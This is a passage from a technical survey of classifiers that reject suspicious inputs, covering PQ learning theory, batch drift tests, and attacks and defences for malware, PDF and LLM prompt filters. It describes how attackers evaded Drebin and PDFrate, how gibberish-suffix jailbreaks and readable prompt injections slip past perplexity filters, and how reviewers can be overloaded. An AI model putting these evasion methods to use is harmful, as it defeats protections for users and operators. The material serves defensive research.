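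Allowing for unlucky cases, the proof gives a lower limit of about 0.09% on the expected sum of errors and rejections, while the upper limits above add up to 30%. The two limits shrink at the same rate, apart from a logarithmic factor, but the upper is more than 300 times the lower, so the guarantee may greatly overstate Rejectron's errors and rejections in practice. A related proof shows that an algorithm needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ training examples and $d/\epsilon^2$ test inputs, so more of one cannot make up for too few of the other.

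### URejectron and the handwriting experiments

A variant called URejectron ignores the training labels, so a designer can combine it with any separately trained classifier, including one with many classes. It searches for pairs of classifiers that agree on all the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs, and it rejects the inputs on which they disagree. The search is harder, and URejectron rejects some inputs unnecessarily, because it also considers pairs that the training labels would have ruled out.

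Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on EMNIST, using 56,000 training images of eight lower-case letters. They built two test sets of 48,000 images. Half of each set consisted of new images of lower-case letters. The other half of the natural set consisted of capitals. For the other half of the adversarial set, the attacker found one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 near-copies, each with a single pixel changed by at most 4 on a scale of 256 levels.

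The simplified version trains one model to distinguish training images from test images and rejects the images that look most like test images. Before any attack, the two classifiers it protected, a random forest and a small neural network, had error rates of 3.6% and 1.3%. With a suitable threshold, the method had a low error rate on accepted test images and a low false rejection rate, and most of the images it rejected were near-copies or capitals.

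For comparison they used SelectiveNet, a neural network trained with a reject option but without access to the test set.

| Images | Rejected by SelectiveNet | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lower-case letters | 21.1% | 0.02% |
| Half capitals | 45.9% | 0.8% |
| Half near-copies of errors | 24.0% | 76.8% |

SelectiveNet handled the capitals well but failed on the repeated errors, as the theory predicts for any rule fixed in advance. The 76.8% figure cannot be the error rate over all accepted images in the mixed set, because half of that set was ordinary letters, and SelectiveNet accepted 79% of those with almost no errors. This caps the overall rate at about 48%. The 76.8% may be the error rate on the near-copies alone.

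The adversarial set was also easy for URejectron, because half of it was eight images repeated thousands of times, which almost any model could learn to recognise. Using 24,000 different misclassified images would have been a better test. The proof for the full algorithm also does not cover the single-round version.

### Testing the assumptions

The guarantee requires one true labelling rule that stays the same from training to testing. Goldwasser and colleagues think this is reasonable for detecting illegal images, where the law defines the category by the image alone, but the rule changes if the law does. The rule must also belong to the class the algorithm searches. A larger class makes this more likely, but it raises $d$ and weakens the limits. The attacker may add examples to the training set, provided their labels are correct.

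A limit on the share of errors gives little protection against an attacker who needs only one success. With 100,000 test inputs, the white-box guarantee allows up to 5,900 wrong answers, so an attacker who hides a single malicious file in that batch can succeed well within the limit. The guarantee is more useful against spam and other attacks that are worthwhile only in large numbers.

A small share of wrong training labels can cause much larger losses at test time. Suppose ten rare kinds of input each make up 1% of the training data and are all labelled "negative", but one kind is really positive, so 1% of the training labels are wrong. If an attacker spreads the test set evenly over the ten kinds, a system that accepts them all makes errors on 10% of the test set. Rejecting all ten kinds avoids these errors but also rejects 10% of ordinary inputs. Rejecting four of the kinds at random rejects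 4% of ordinary inputs and leaves an expected error rate of 6%, so the total is again 10%.

This is a case of a general theorem. If the best rule in the class can be wrong on a share $\eta$ of the labels, no algorithm can guarantee that errors and rejections add up to less than $\sqrt{\eta/8}$. Rejectron's own bounds under such noise are much higher, at about 30% for errors and 57% for false rejections when $\eta=1\%$ in both training and test data and examples are unlimited.

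Purely random labelling mistakes are less of a problem in principle, because extra data can average them out. But Goldwasser and colleagues' method for doing so needs on the order of $dn^2/\delta^2$ additional examples, which is about $10^{15}$ for the example with $d=10$.

The system may also reject much of the test set. This is the right response when many inputs are unlike the training data, but it can be harmful when those inputs come from people whom the training data left out. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning to classify gender from photographs of faces. Commercial systems for that task have been highly inaccurate on darker-skinned faces, probably because of unrepresentative training data, and a reject option would turn those errors into a higher rejection rate for darker-skinned faces. Goldwasser and colleagues recommend collecting more diverse data or not using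 machine learning at all.

### The cost of finding the best classifier

Each round of Rejectron requires finding the classifier with the fewest errors on a data set that might not be fit perfectly by any classifier in the class. This problem is NP-hard even for very simple classes. The theorem shows that enough data exists to solve the problem, but for many classes it does not provide a fast algorithm.

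In 2021, Kalai and Kanade proved that PQ learning is computationally equivalent to reliable agnostic learning, which requires an algorithm to avoid almost all errors of one kind, such as false positives, even if no rule in the class fits the data. As Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) recount in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, reliable agnostic learning is easier than minimising all errors but harder than learning from perfectly labelled data. It is difficult even for conjunctions, which are rules of the form "all of these features are present". A fast method for learning conjunctions this way would also give a fast method for learning DNF formulas, which join several conjunctions with "or". Researchers have sought a fast method for DNF formulas for decades without success.

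In testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), the algorithm accepts or rejects the test set as a whole. It must accept when the test and training distributions are the same, and if it accepts, its classifier must have a low error rate on the test distribution. Klivans and colleagues proved in May 2026 that TDS learning is no easier than PQ learning when the training distribution can be anything, although a TDS learner never has to decide which inputs are foreign.

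Their proof converts any TDS algorithm into a PQ algorithm. If the TDS algorithm accepts the test set, its classifier meets the PQ requirement without rejecting any inputs. If it rejects the test set, it has distinguished a sample of $m$ test inputs from a sample of $m$ training inputs. When the training inputs are replaced with test inputs one at a time, the probability of rejection rises from low to high over the $m$ replacements, so at least one replacement raises it by an amount on the order of $1/m$. That replacement provides a weak test of whether a single input comes from the training or the test distribution.

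The conversion uses such weak tests repeatedly to divide the input space into three kinds of region. In regions where the TDS algorithm accepts, the system uses the algorithm's classifier. The system rejects inputs in regions that contain almost only test inputs. In regions that contain almost only training inputs, the system can assign any label, because too few test inputs fall there to cause many errors. Because of this conversion, the known obstacles to PQ learning also apply to TDS learning, even for halfspaces, the rules that split the space with a flat boundary.

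### Label queries and known training distributions

Klivans and colleagues also avoided these obstacles for halfspaces. Before it receives the test set, their algorithm can query the true label of any point it chooses. These queries let it estimate the direction $w$ of the true boundary very precisely.

Suppose all inputs and $w$ have length 1, and many inputs have a margin $|w\cdot x|$ of at least 0.3. If the estimate $\hat w$ is within 0.1 of $w$, $\hat w\cdot x$ and $w\cdot x$ differ by at most 0.1. A system that accepts only inputs with $|\hat w\cdot x|\ge0.2$ therefore labels every accepted input correctly and accepts every input with a margin of 0.3 or more. If too few inputs have a large margin, the algorithm first transforms the data so that a reasonable share of them do. It then repeats the process on the inputs it has not yet labelled, until only a small share of the training distribution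 remains.

This rejection rule does not depend on the test inputs, so the system can apply it to one input at a time. An attacker gains nothing by repeating a known error, because the classifier labels accepted inputs correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues needed the test set because they had labels only where there was training data, whereas queries provide labels in regions the training data doesn't cover. However, someone has to answer the queries, and a point chosen by an algorithm may correspond to an image of static, which has no correct class.

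The other way to get a fast algorithm is to assume that the training distribution is known and well-behaved, such as a bell curve or uniformly random bit strings. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, May 2026) uses this assumption to speed up PQ learning considerably. The method first learns a 0/1 classifier $\hat f$ from the training data, then removes suspicious test inputs step by step.

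At each step, the algorithm looks for a polynomial $p$ for which the average of $\hat f(x)\,p(x)$ over the remaining test inputs is much larger than the average of $\hat f(x)\,|p(x)|$ over the training data. If it finds one, there is a threshold $\tau$ such that the region

$$\hat f(x)\,|p(x)|>\tau$$

holds a much larger share of the test inputs than of the training inputs, and the algorithm rejects that region. It does the same with $1-\hat f$ in place of $\hat f$, to cover the inputs that $\hat f$ labels 0. Since each step removes far more test inputs than training inputs, the false rejection rate stays low. The name comes from Chow parameters, which are averages of a classifier's output multiplied by products of features.

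The filter cannot require the average of $\hat f$ on the test set to match its average on the training data. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the test inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and $\hat f$ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. Every test input resembles the training data, but the average of $\hat f$ is 1 on the test set and 0.5 on the training data. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore require only that the test average be at most a fixed multiple of the training average.

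The proof works for rules that fit between two low-degree polynomials, one always above the rule and one always below, with a small average gap between them. Earlier methods needed the average squared gap to be small, which can require polynomials of much higher degree. The table compares running times for a constant error and rejection rate, with $k$ features and formulas of size $s$.

| Rules | Training distribution | Earlier methods | Iterative Chow Filtering |
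|---|---|---|---|
| DNF formulas | even over bit strings | $k^{\tilde O(\sqrt s)}$ | $k^{O(\log^2 s)}$ |
| Thresholds of quadratic polynomials | even over bit strings | $2^{O(k)}$ | polynomial in $k$ |
| Combinations of a fixed number of halfspaces | a broad family that includes bell curves | none | polynomial in $k$ |

These advances are theoretical. For a formula of size 1,000, $\log_2^2 s$ is about 100, and a computation with $k^{100}$ steps is impossible even for small $k$. Photographs and emails also don't follow any of the distributions these results assume. Label noise still weakens the guarantee too. If the best rule is wrong on 1% of the training labels and the system may reject 10% of ordinary inputs, this noise alone can add up to 20 percentage points to the limit on test errors.

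Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, extended Rejectron from single answers to sequences of actions, such as driving. Their system, SeqRejectron, must be trained on recordings of an expert's actions in one environment and on recordings from a new environment that show the situations but not the actions. It then follows one policy that fits the expert's actions and stops as soon as any of a small set of other policies that also fit would act differently. Running Rejectron separately at each step would multiply the amount of data their proof requires by the square of the number of steps, or 10,000 for a sequence of 100. SeqRejectron avoids this factor by checking whole sequences, but it assumes that stopping is safe.

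### Flagging whole batches

Statistical tests can also flag a suspicious batch without assuming anything about the labelling rule. They measure how different the batch is from a reference set of ordinary inputs. To set the threshold for this difference, a permutation test pools the two sets, splits the pool at random many times and measures the difference between the two parts of each split. If the threshold is the level that 5% of the random splits exceed, the test flags at most about 5% of batches that come from the same distribution as the reference set. Unlike TDS learning, the test does not guarantee that the classifier is accurate on batches that pass.

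Older tests mainly compared the average features of the two sets. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, June 2026) compares how widely the features spread within each set and how each image's features vary when the test adds random noise to the image. On CIFAR-10, USAD flagged every batch of ten images when all ten had been altered by up to 4/255 per pixel. An earlier test that compares averages flagged 29% of these batches.

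Zhou and colleagues then had the attacker reduce the test's own measure of difference while fooling the classifier. Detection fell to 82% for batches of ten but was 99.8% for batches of 20. When the measure of spread was used alone, its detection rate for batches of ten fell from 100% to 19%. USAD flagged only 45% of batches from a different detector-aware attack, even with 50 images in each. This attack also kept the total change to each image small. It used a single weight for the evasion term, so an attacker who tried several might do better.

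A harmless change in the inputs can also trigger the test. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of ordinary photographs of the same ten classes, the two measures flagged 8% and 10% of batches instead of the intended 5%. With the thresholds raised until only 1% of these batches triggered an alarm, the test still detected over 99% of attacks not designed to evade it.

Attackers can also hide their inputs among ordinary ones. The table shows the share of batches that USAD flagged when only some of the images were adversarial. The changes were at most 8/255, and the attacker did not know about the test.

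| Adversarial share | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 89% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 32% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 9% | 11% |
| 1% | no adversarial images | 6% | 7% |

When 1% or 2% of a batch is adversarial, the test flags it barely more often than an ordinary batch. Zhou and colleagues show that halving the adversarial share requires about four times as much data for the same reliability. Larger batches help only up to a point, because the effective amount of data, $nm/(n+m)$ for a reference set of $n$ inputs and a batch of $m$, cannot exceed $n$. With their reference set of 100 images, increasing the batch from 50 to 1,000 raises the effective amount only from 33 to 91.

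Checking each input separately is no easier when attacks are this rare. If ten of 1,000 inputs are adversarial, a detector with a 5% false rejection rate rejects about 50 ordinary inputs, five times the number of attacks.

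## Rejection in spam, malware and prompt filters

Attackers have less freedom to alter spam or malware than images. They can usually change each pixel of an image independently, but a spam message must still make sense to its reader and a malicious file must still run. This can help a rejection rule, because many feature vectors that would fool the system do not correspond to any working attack.

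### Changing features and changing files

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call the set of real objects, such as apps or documents, the "problem space". A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns an object $z$ into a feature vector $x=\varphi(z)$. With images, an attacker can use the gradient of the classifier's score to work out how to change the pixels. With software, $\varphi$ is usually neither differentiable nor invertible, so an attacker may know which features would evade the detector without knowing how to build a file that has them.

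Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on a real attack. The attacker needs changes that a program can make automatically. The altered object must keep its function, look plausible to a person who inspects it, and survive clean-up steps such as the removal of unused code. Meeting these constraints tends to alter other features too. If $\delta$ is the change the attacker wanted and $\eta$ the side effects, the altered object $T(z)$ has the features

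$$\varphi(T(z))=x+\delta+\eta.$$

An attacker who adds a function call to malware must also add the code that the function depends on. This extra code can make the file look more or less malicious.

Every successful real attack corresponds to a successful attack in feature space that respects the same limits, so a defence that withstands every permitted change to the features also withstands every real attack. Not every successful attack in feature space corresponds to a real one, so tests that edit only feature vectors may overstate the danger.

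Suppose a detector counts the scripts and fonts in a document. Ordinary documents lie near (0, 10), with no scripts and ten fonts, and the detector accepts anything within two units of that point. A malicious file at (3, 0) needs its three scripts to work, but the attacker can add fonts. Adding fonts can bring the file no closer than (3, 10), three units away, so the detector rejects it. If the attack needed only one script, the file could reach (1, 10) and pass. Rejection therefore works best when an attack needs something that ordinary files rarely contain. It works less well when the features mostly count harmless content, because the attacker can add more of it.

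Pierazzi and colleagues attacked Drebin, a linear SVM that detects Android malware from features such as an app's permissions and web addresses. They copied code from harmless apps into malicious ones and ensured that the added code never ran. Drebin had detected 5,330 of the malicious apps in their test set, and a hardened version had detected 4,108. Excluding cases where their software crashed, every altered app evaded the detector, usually after a few minutes of computation. In the stronger version of the attack, they kept adding code until the app's score was typical of harmless apps, so rejecting only uncertain cases would not have stopped it.

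### Imitating harmless PDFs

PDFrate is a public service that scores PDF files for signs of malware. It computes 202 features, such as the number of fonts and the length of the author's name, and passes them to 1,000 decision trees. The score is the share of trees that classify the file as malicious. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov attacked the live service with 100 malicious files from its training data.

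The attackers knew 135 of PDFrate's features and could set 35 of them freely and increase another 33. They added text that PDFrate counted but PDF readers ignored, so the files still worked. One attack made 30 versions of each malicious file, each copying the features of a different harmless document, and submitted the version that scored as least malicious on a local copy of the classifier. A second attack followed the gradient of a substitute SVM, using Biggio and colleagues' density term to keep the result close to real harmless files.

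Before the attack, nearly all the files scored 100%. An attacker who knew only the features could lower the median score to about 33%, and one who also knew the training data and the classifier type could lower it to about 28%. A separate analysis service confirmed that the altered files were still malicious.

The constraints on real files limited the attack. In one example, the attack's target values included zero JavaScript markers and a negative file size. The file kept its original three markers because the method could only add content, and a negative size is impossible. But the added content included 86 fonts and 29 pages, and such additions were enough for the attack to succeed on most files.

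PDFrate's designers had anticipated another attack, which set the most informative features to values typical of harmless files. It worked well when Šrndić and Laskov edited the feature vectors directly but was ineffective when they built real files, because changing some features altered others. The designers had proposed defending against this attack by training on examples of it. That stopped this attack, but detection accuracy against the imitation attack was below 10%.

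### Rejecting when the trees disagree

PDFrate's designers responded with a reject option. Smutz and Stavrou (2016), in *When a Tree Falls*, observe that the trees tend to agree on files similar to the training data. Each tree learned from a different random selection of examples and features, so on unfamiliar files the trees extrapolate differently and their votes split. If a share $v$ of the trees votes "malicious", the agreement is

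$$A=2\,\big|v-\tfrac12\big|.$$

If the required agreement is 50%, the system labels a file "uncertain" when 25% to 75% of the trees vote "malicious". The rule does not directly measure how far a file is from the training data, and it also rejects familiar files that are ambiguous.

Smutz and Stavrou tested it on 100,000 PDFs from a real network, of which 273 were malicious. The classifier that Šrndić and Laskov had attacked labelled 1.6% of the harmless files and 19 of the malicious ones as uncertain, and it labelled none of the malicious files as harmless. The table shows the same classifier's results on attacks, with 100 files per row.

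| Attack | Accepted as harmless | Uncertain | Flagged as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, attacker knows the features | 2 | 96 | 2 |
| Imitation, attacker also knows the training data and classifier | 33 | 67 | 0 |
| Slope of a substitute SVM, attacker knows the features | 7 | 93 | 0 |
| Script inserted into a harmless PDF | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Program hidden in a harmless PDF | 77 | 23 | 0 |
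| Malicious PDF hidden in a harmless PDF | 93 | 7 | 0 |

The rule caught most of the imitations but did much worse when the attacker started with a harmless file and hid something in it. A second classifier, trained on more than 100,000 documents, accepted none of the files with inserted scripts or hidden programs, but it accepted 81 of the 100 with a hidden PDF because the hidden file was compressed and PDFrate's features could not reflect its contents. Once extracted, the hidden file scored at least 97.6% on both classifiers. Unpacking files before computing their features would counter this attack.

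Disagreement among classifiers can also help SVMs. A single SVM gave the files made by the slope-following attack an average probability of 8.9% of being malicious. Smutz and Stavrou then trained 100 SVMs, each on a random subset of the features, and this group accepted 3% to 8% of the attack files. It was uncertain about 7 of 100 harmless files. Training each SVM on a random subset of the examples instead did not help. However, the attack had targeted a single SVM, so the result does not show how well the group would resist an attack built for it. Nowroozi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023) applied one-and-a-half-class systems, which combine classifiers differently, to network security in *Employing Deep Ensemble Learning for Improving the Security of Computer Networks*.

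### Malware that changes over time

Malware changes as its authors find new techniques, so a detector trained on last year's samples becomes less accurate over time. Security researchers call this concept drift. Transcend, a system that Jordaney and colleagues introduced in 2017, rejects samples that fit their predicted class poorly. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) presents a faster successor, Transcendent.

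Both systems use a nonconformity score $\alpha$, which grows as a sample becomes less like the earlier examples of a class. The system compares the new sample's score $\alpha_*$ with the set $S$ of scores for known examples of the predicted class:

$$p=\frac{|\{\alpha\in S:\alpha\ge\alpha_*\}|}{|S|}.$$

This conformal p-value is the share of known examples that fit the class no better than the new sample does. A low value means the sample fits the class poorly.

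Suppose the classifier labels a new app "malicious", the nonconformity score is distance from the centre of the malicious class, and ten known malicious apps have the scores

0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2.0, 2.8.

If the new app scores 1.5, three of the ten score at least as high, so $p=0.3$. An app that scores 2.5 gets $p=0.1$, and one that scores 3.5 gets $p=0$. With a threshold of 0.2, the system accepts the label for the first app and rejects it for the other two. If a new malicious app came from the same source as the ten known ones, it would be equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the ranking by score. The system would reject it in the top two places, so the false rejection rate is 2/11, or about 18%.

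A conformal rule rejects inputs far from the training data only if its nonconformity score measures that distance. For a linear SVM, Barbero and colleagues suggest using closeness to the boundary as the score. In the two-cluster plane, the blind-spot point (6, 12) is six units from the boundary, farther than 99.8% of right-class examples, so its p-value is 0.998 and the system confidently accepts it. If the score were distance from the class centre, the point's p-value would be practically zero.

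The original Transcend retrained the classifier once for every training example. Barbero and colleagues estimate that this would have taken 1.9 years of processor time on their data. Their fastest version sets aside part of the training data to compute the scores in $S$, and took 11.5 hours. Another version, which took about 36 hours, divides the data into ten parts, sets each aside in turn to compute the scores, and accepts a label by majority vote.

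Drebin was trained on Android apps from 2014 and tested on each month of the next four years. The measure was F1, which combines the share of flagged apps that are malicious with the share of malicious apps that the system flags. Without rejection, Drebin became worse than random guessing in under a year, and its F1 over the four years averaged 0.44 to 0.48. On the apps that Transcendent accepted, the average was 0.76 to 0.95, depending on the version. Rejecting apps based on the classifier's own probabilities instead gave only 0.39 to 0.53.

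In two of the three versions, the rejected apps had an F1 of zero, and Barbero and colleagues conclude that Drebin would have misclassified all of them. That does not follow, because F1 does not count harmless apps that a classifier correctly labels harmless. The system rejected about 26 apps a day, or some 38,600 over four years, but the whole dataset contained only 26,387 malicious apps. At least 12,000 of the rejected apps were therefore harmless, and F1 does not measure how many of those Drebin would have labelled correctly.

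### Drift and deliberate evasion

Drift is partly deliberate, because malware authors try to avoid detection. But most of them are not searching for inputs that a particular rejection rule accepts, and new malware often looks unusual just because it is new. Smutz and Stavrou trained a version of Drebin with one family of malware left out, then tested it on that family. On average, it classified 75% of the unfamiliar samples as uncertain and flagged another 8%, while the original Drebin flagged 51%. It also classified 4.5% of harmless apps as uncertain.

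Good results on drift are weak evidence of resistance to deliberate evasion. Pierazzi and colleagues mixed apps from different dates at random so that outdated training data would not make their attack easier. The stronger version of the attack gave malicious apps scores typical of harmless ones. If Transcendent used closeness to the boundary as its nonconformity score, it should accept these apps because they would fit the harmless class well, but neither group tested this.

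### Perplexity filters for prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a chatbot comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Some programs create jailbreaks by appending a string of apparent gibberish to the request. The string looks nothing like ordinary writing, so a language model that assigns probabilities to text can help detect it.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2, an older language model, for this purpose. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and estimates the probability of each token given the ones before it. The perplexity of a prompt with $t$ tokens is

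$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big).$$

A single unusual word can give a short prompt an extreme perplexity. If each token in a four-token prompt has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. If one of them instead has a probability of 0.00001, the perplexity rises to 100. In a 40-token prompt, the same change would raise it only from 10 to 12.6.

About 90% of the 1,407 attacks that Alon and Kamfonas generated by machine had a perplexity above 1,000, and all the ones they considered real attacks were above 200. But some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These were often short, or contained program code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), also using GPT-2, misspelling the last word of "This film is good"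 as "goodd" raises the sentence's perplexity from 137 to 1,045. A threshold of 1,000, close to the best that Alon and Kamfonas found, would reject the misspelt sentence.

A small classifier that used both perplexity and length reduced false rejections, since the attacks were long and the ordinary prompts with the highest perplexity were short. It caught 355 of 359 machine-generated attacks in the test set. Based on its reported scores, it wrongly rejected at most two or three of about 26,000 ordinary prompts, although those prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts. It missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, which had perplexity as low as that of normal text.

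In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain and colleagues (2023) tested a plain perplexity filter and one that computes perplexity separately for each stretch of the prompt. Alon and Kamfonas report an average false rejection rate of roughly 7% on a standard set of harmless instructions. Jain and colleagues call perplexity filtering on its own "heavy-handed". Attackers who knew about such filters have evaded them.

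Later work found similar strengths and weaknesses. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a perplexity filter against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads, such as an email. The filter worked extremely well against unreadable attacks but poorly against readable ones, and the paper warns that it can wrongly reject code, web addresses and mathematics. The filter needs little extra computation because a model calculates token probabilities anyway. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* scores individual tokens instead of whole prompts, which can show where the suspicious text is.

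As of July 2026, widely used open-source tools still made little use of anomaly scores. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, found that they relied on lists of known attack phrases, classifiers trained on labelled attacks, and searches for similar past attacks, all of which detect inputs that resemble known attacks.

Munirathinam's own proposals include an analysis of how perplexity varies along a prompt, but this was only a design. Another, a detector for sudden changes in writing style, was already in use. It got a perfect score on artificial test data released with the paper, but scored zero on 50 new business documents, 30 of which contained reworded attacks. The combination of this detector and two others caught 73% of those attacks. Many injected instructions are hard to detect as anomalies because they are ordinary, fluent sentences.

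### What happens to rejected inputs

Mail filters often quarantine doubtful messages. A malware filter can run a suspicious file in an isolated environment and record what it does, which takes longer than computing features. Barbero and colleagues suggest matching the response to how certain the classifier is. For example, a website could ask the owner of a possibly fake account to solve a simple puzzle, and demand proof of identity only when the classifier is sure the account is fake.

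Human review quickly becomes expensive. Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day. Suppose a company screens 100,000 ordinary PDFs a day with PDFrate's second classifier. The table applies the rates Smutz and Stavrou measured for different levels of required agreement. The attack files in the last column imitate harmless PDFs, and the attacker knew the classifier's features and type but not its training data.

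| Required agreement | Ordinary PDFs rejected per day | Days of review work they create | Attack files accepted, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 0.7 | 69 |
| 20% | 147 | 1.8 | 31 |
| 30% | 256 | 3.2 | 12 |
| 50% | 456 | 5.7 | 7 |
| 80% | 1,270 | 15.9 | 0 |

The reviewers can keep up only at the 10% setting, which accepts most of the attack files. At 50%, the false rejection rate is below half a percent, but the company would need almost six times as many reviewers. A false rejection rate of 5%, common in research on OOD detection, would send the reviewers 5,000 ordinary files a day. The company could run automatic checks on the rejected files first and send reviewers only the files that remain unresolved.

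Reviewed inputs are also useful for retraining. Among 10,000 new documents, Smutz and Stavrou found 200 that PDFrate's original classifier had either flagged as malicious or been uncertain about. Adding just these 200 to the training data, with correct labels, cut the number of harmless files in the uncertain range from 1,611 to 209, while adding all 10,000 cut it to 182. Retraining this way gives outsiders some influence over the training data, since anyone who can get an input rejected may get it added. Smutz and Stavrou saw no obvious way to exploit this, but they considered any attack that did important.

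Attackers can also overload the reviewers. Getting a file rejected is much easier than getting a malicious one accepted, because almost any strange file will do. Suppose the company uses the 10% setting and an attacker sends 1,000 strange files a day. Reviewers receive 1,059 files a day and can process 80, so the backlog grows by 979. After ten days it amounts to about four months of work, and any legitimate document sent for review then must wait behind it. Blocking all unreviewed files would cut off legitimate senders, and releasing them would let attacks through. Limiting each sender and grouping near-identical files can reduce the load, but these measures help less if the attacker uses many accounts and varies the files.
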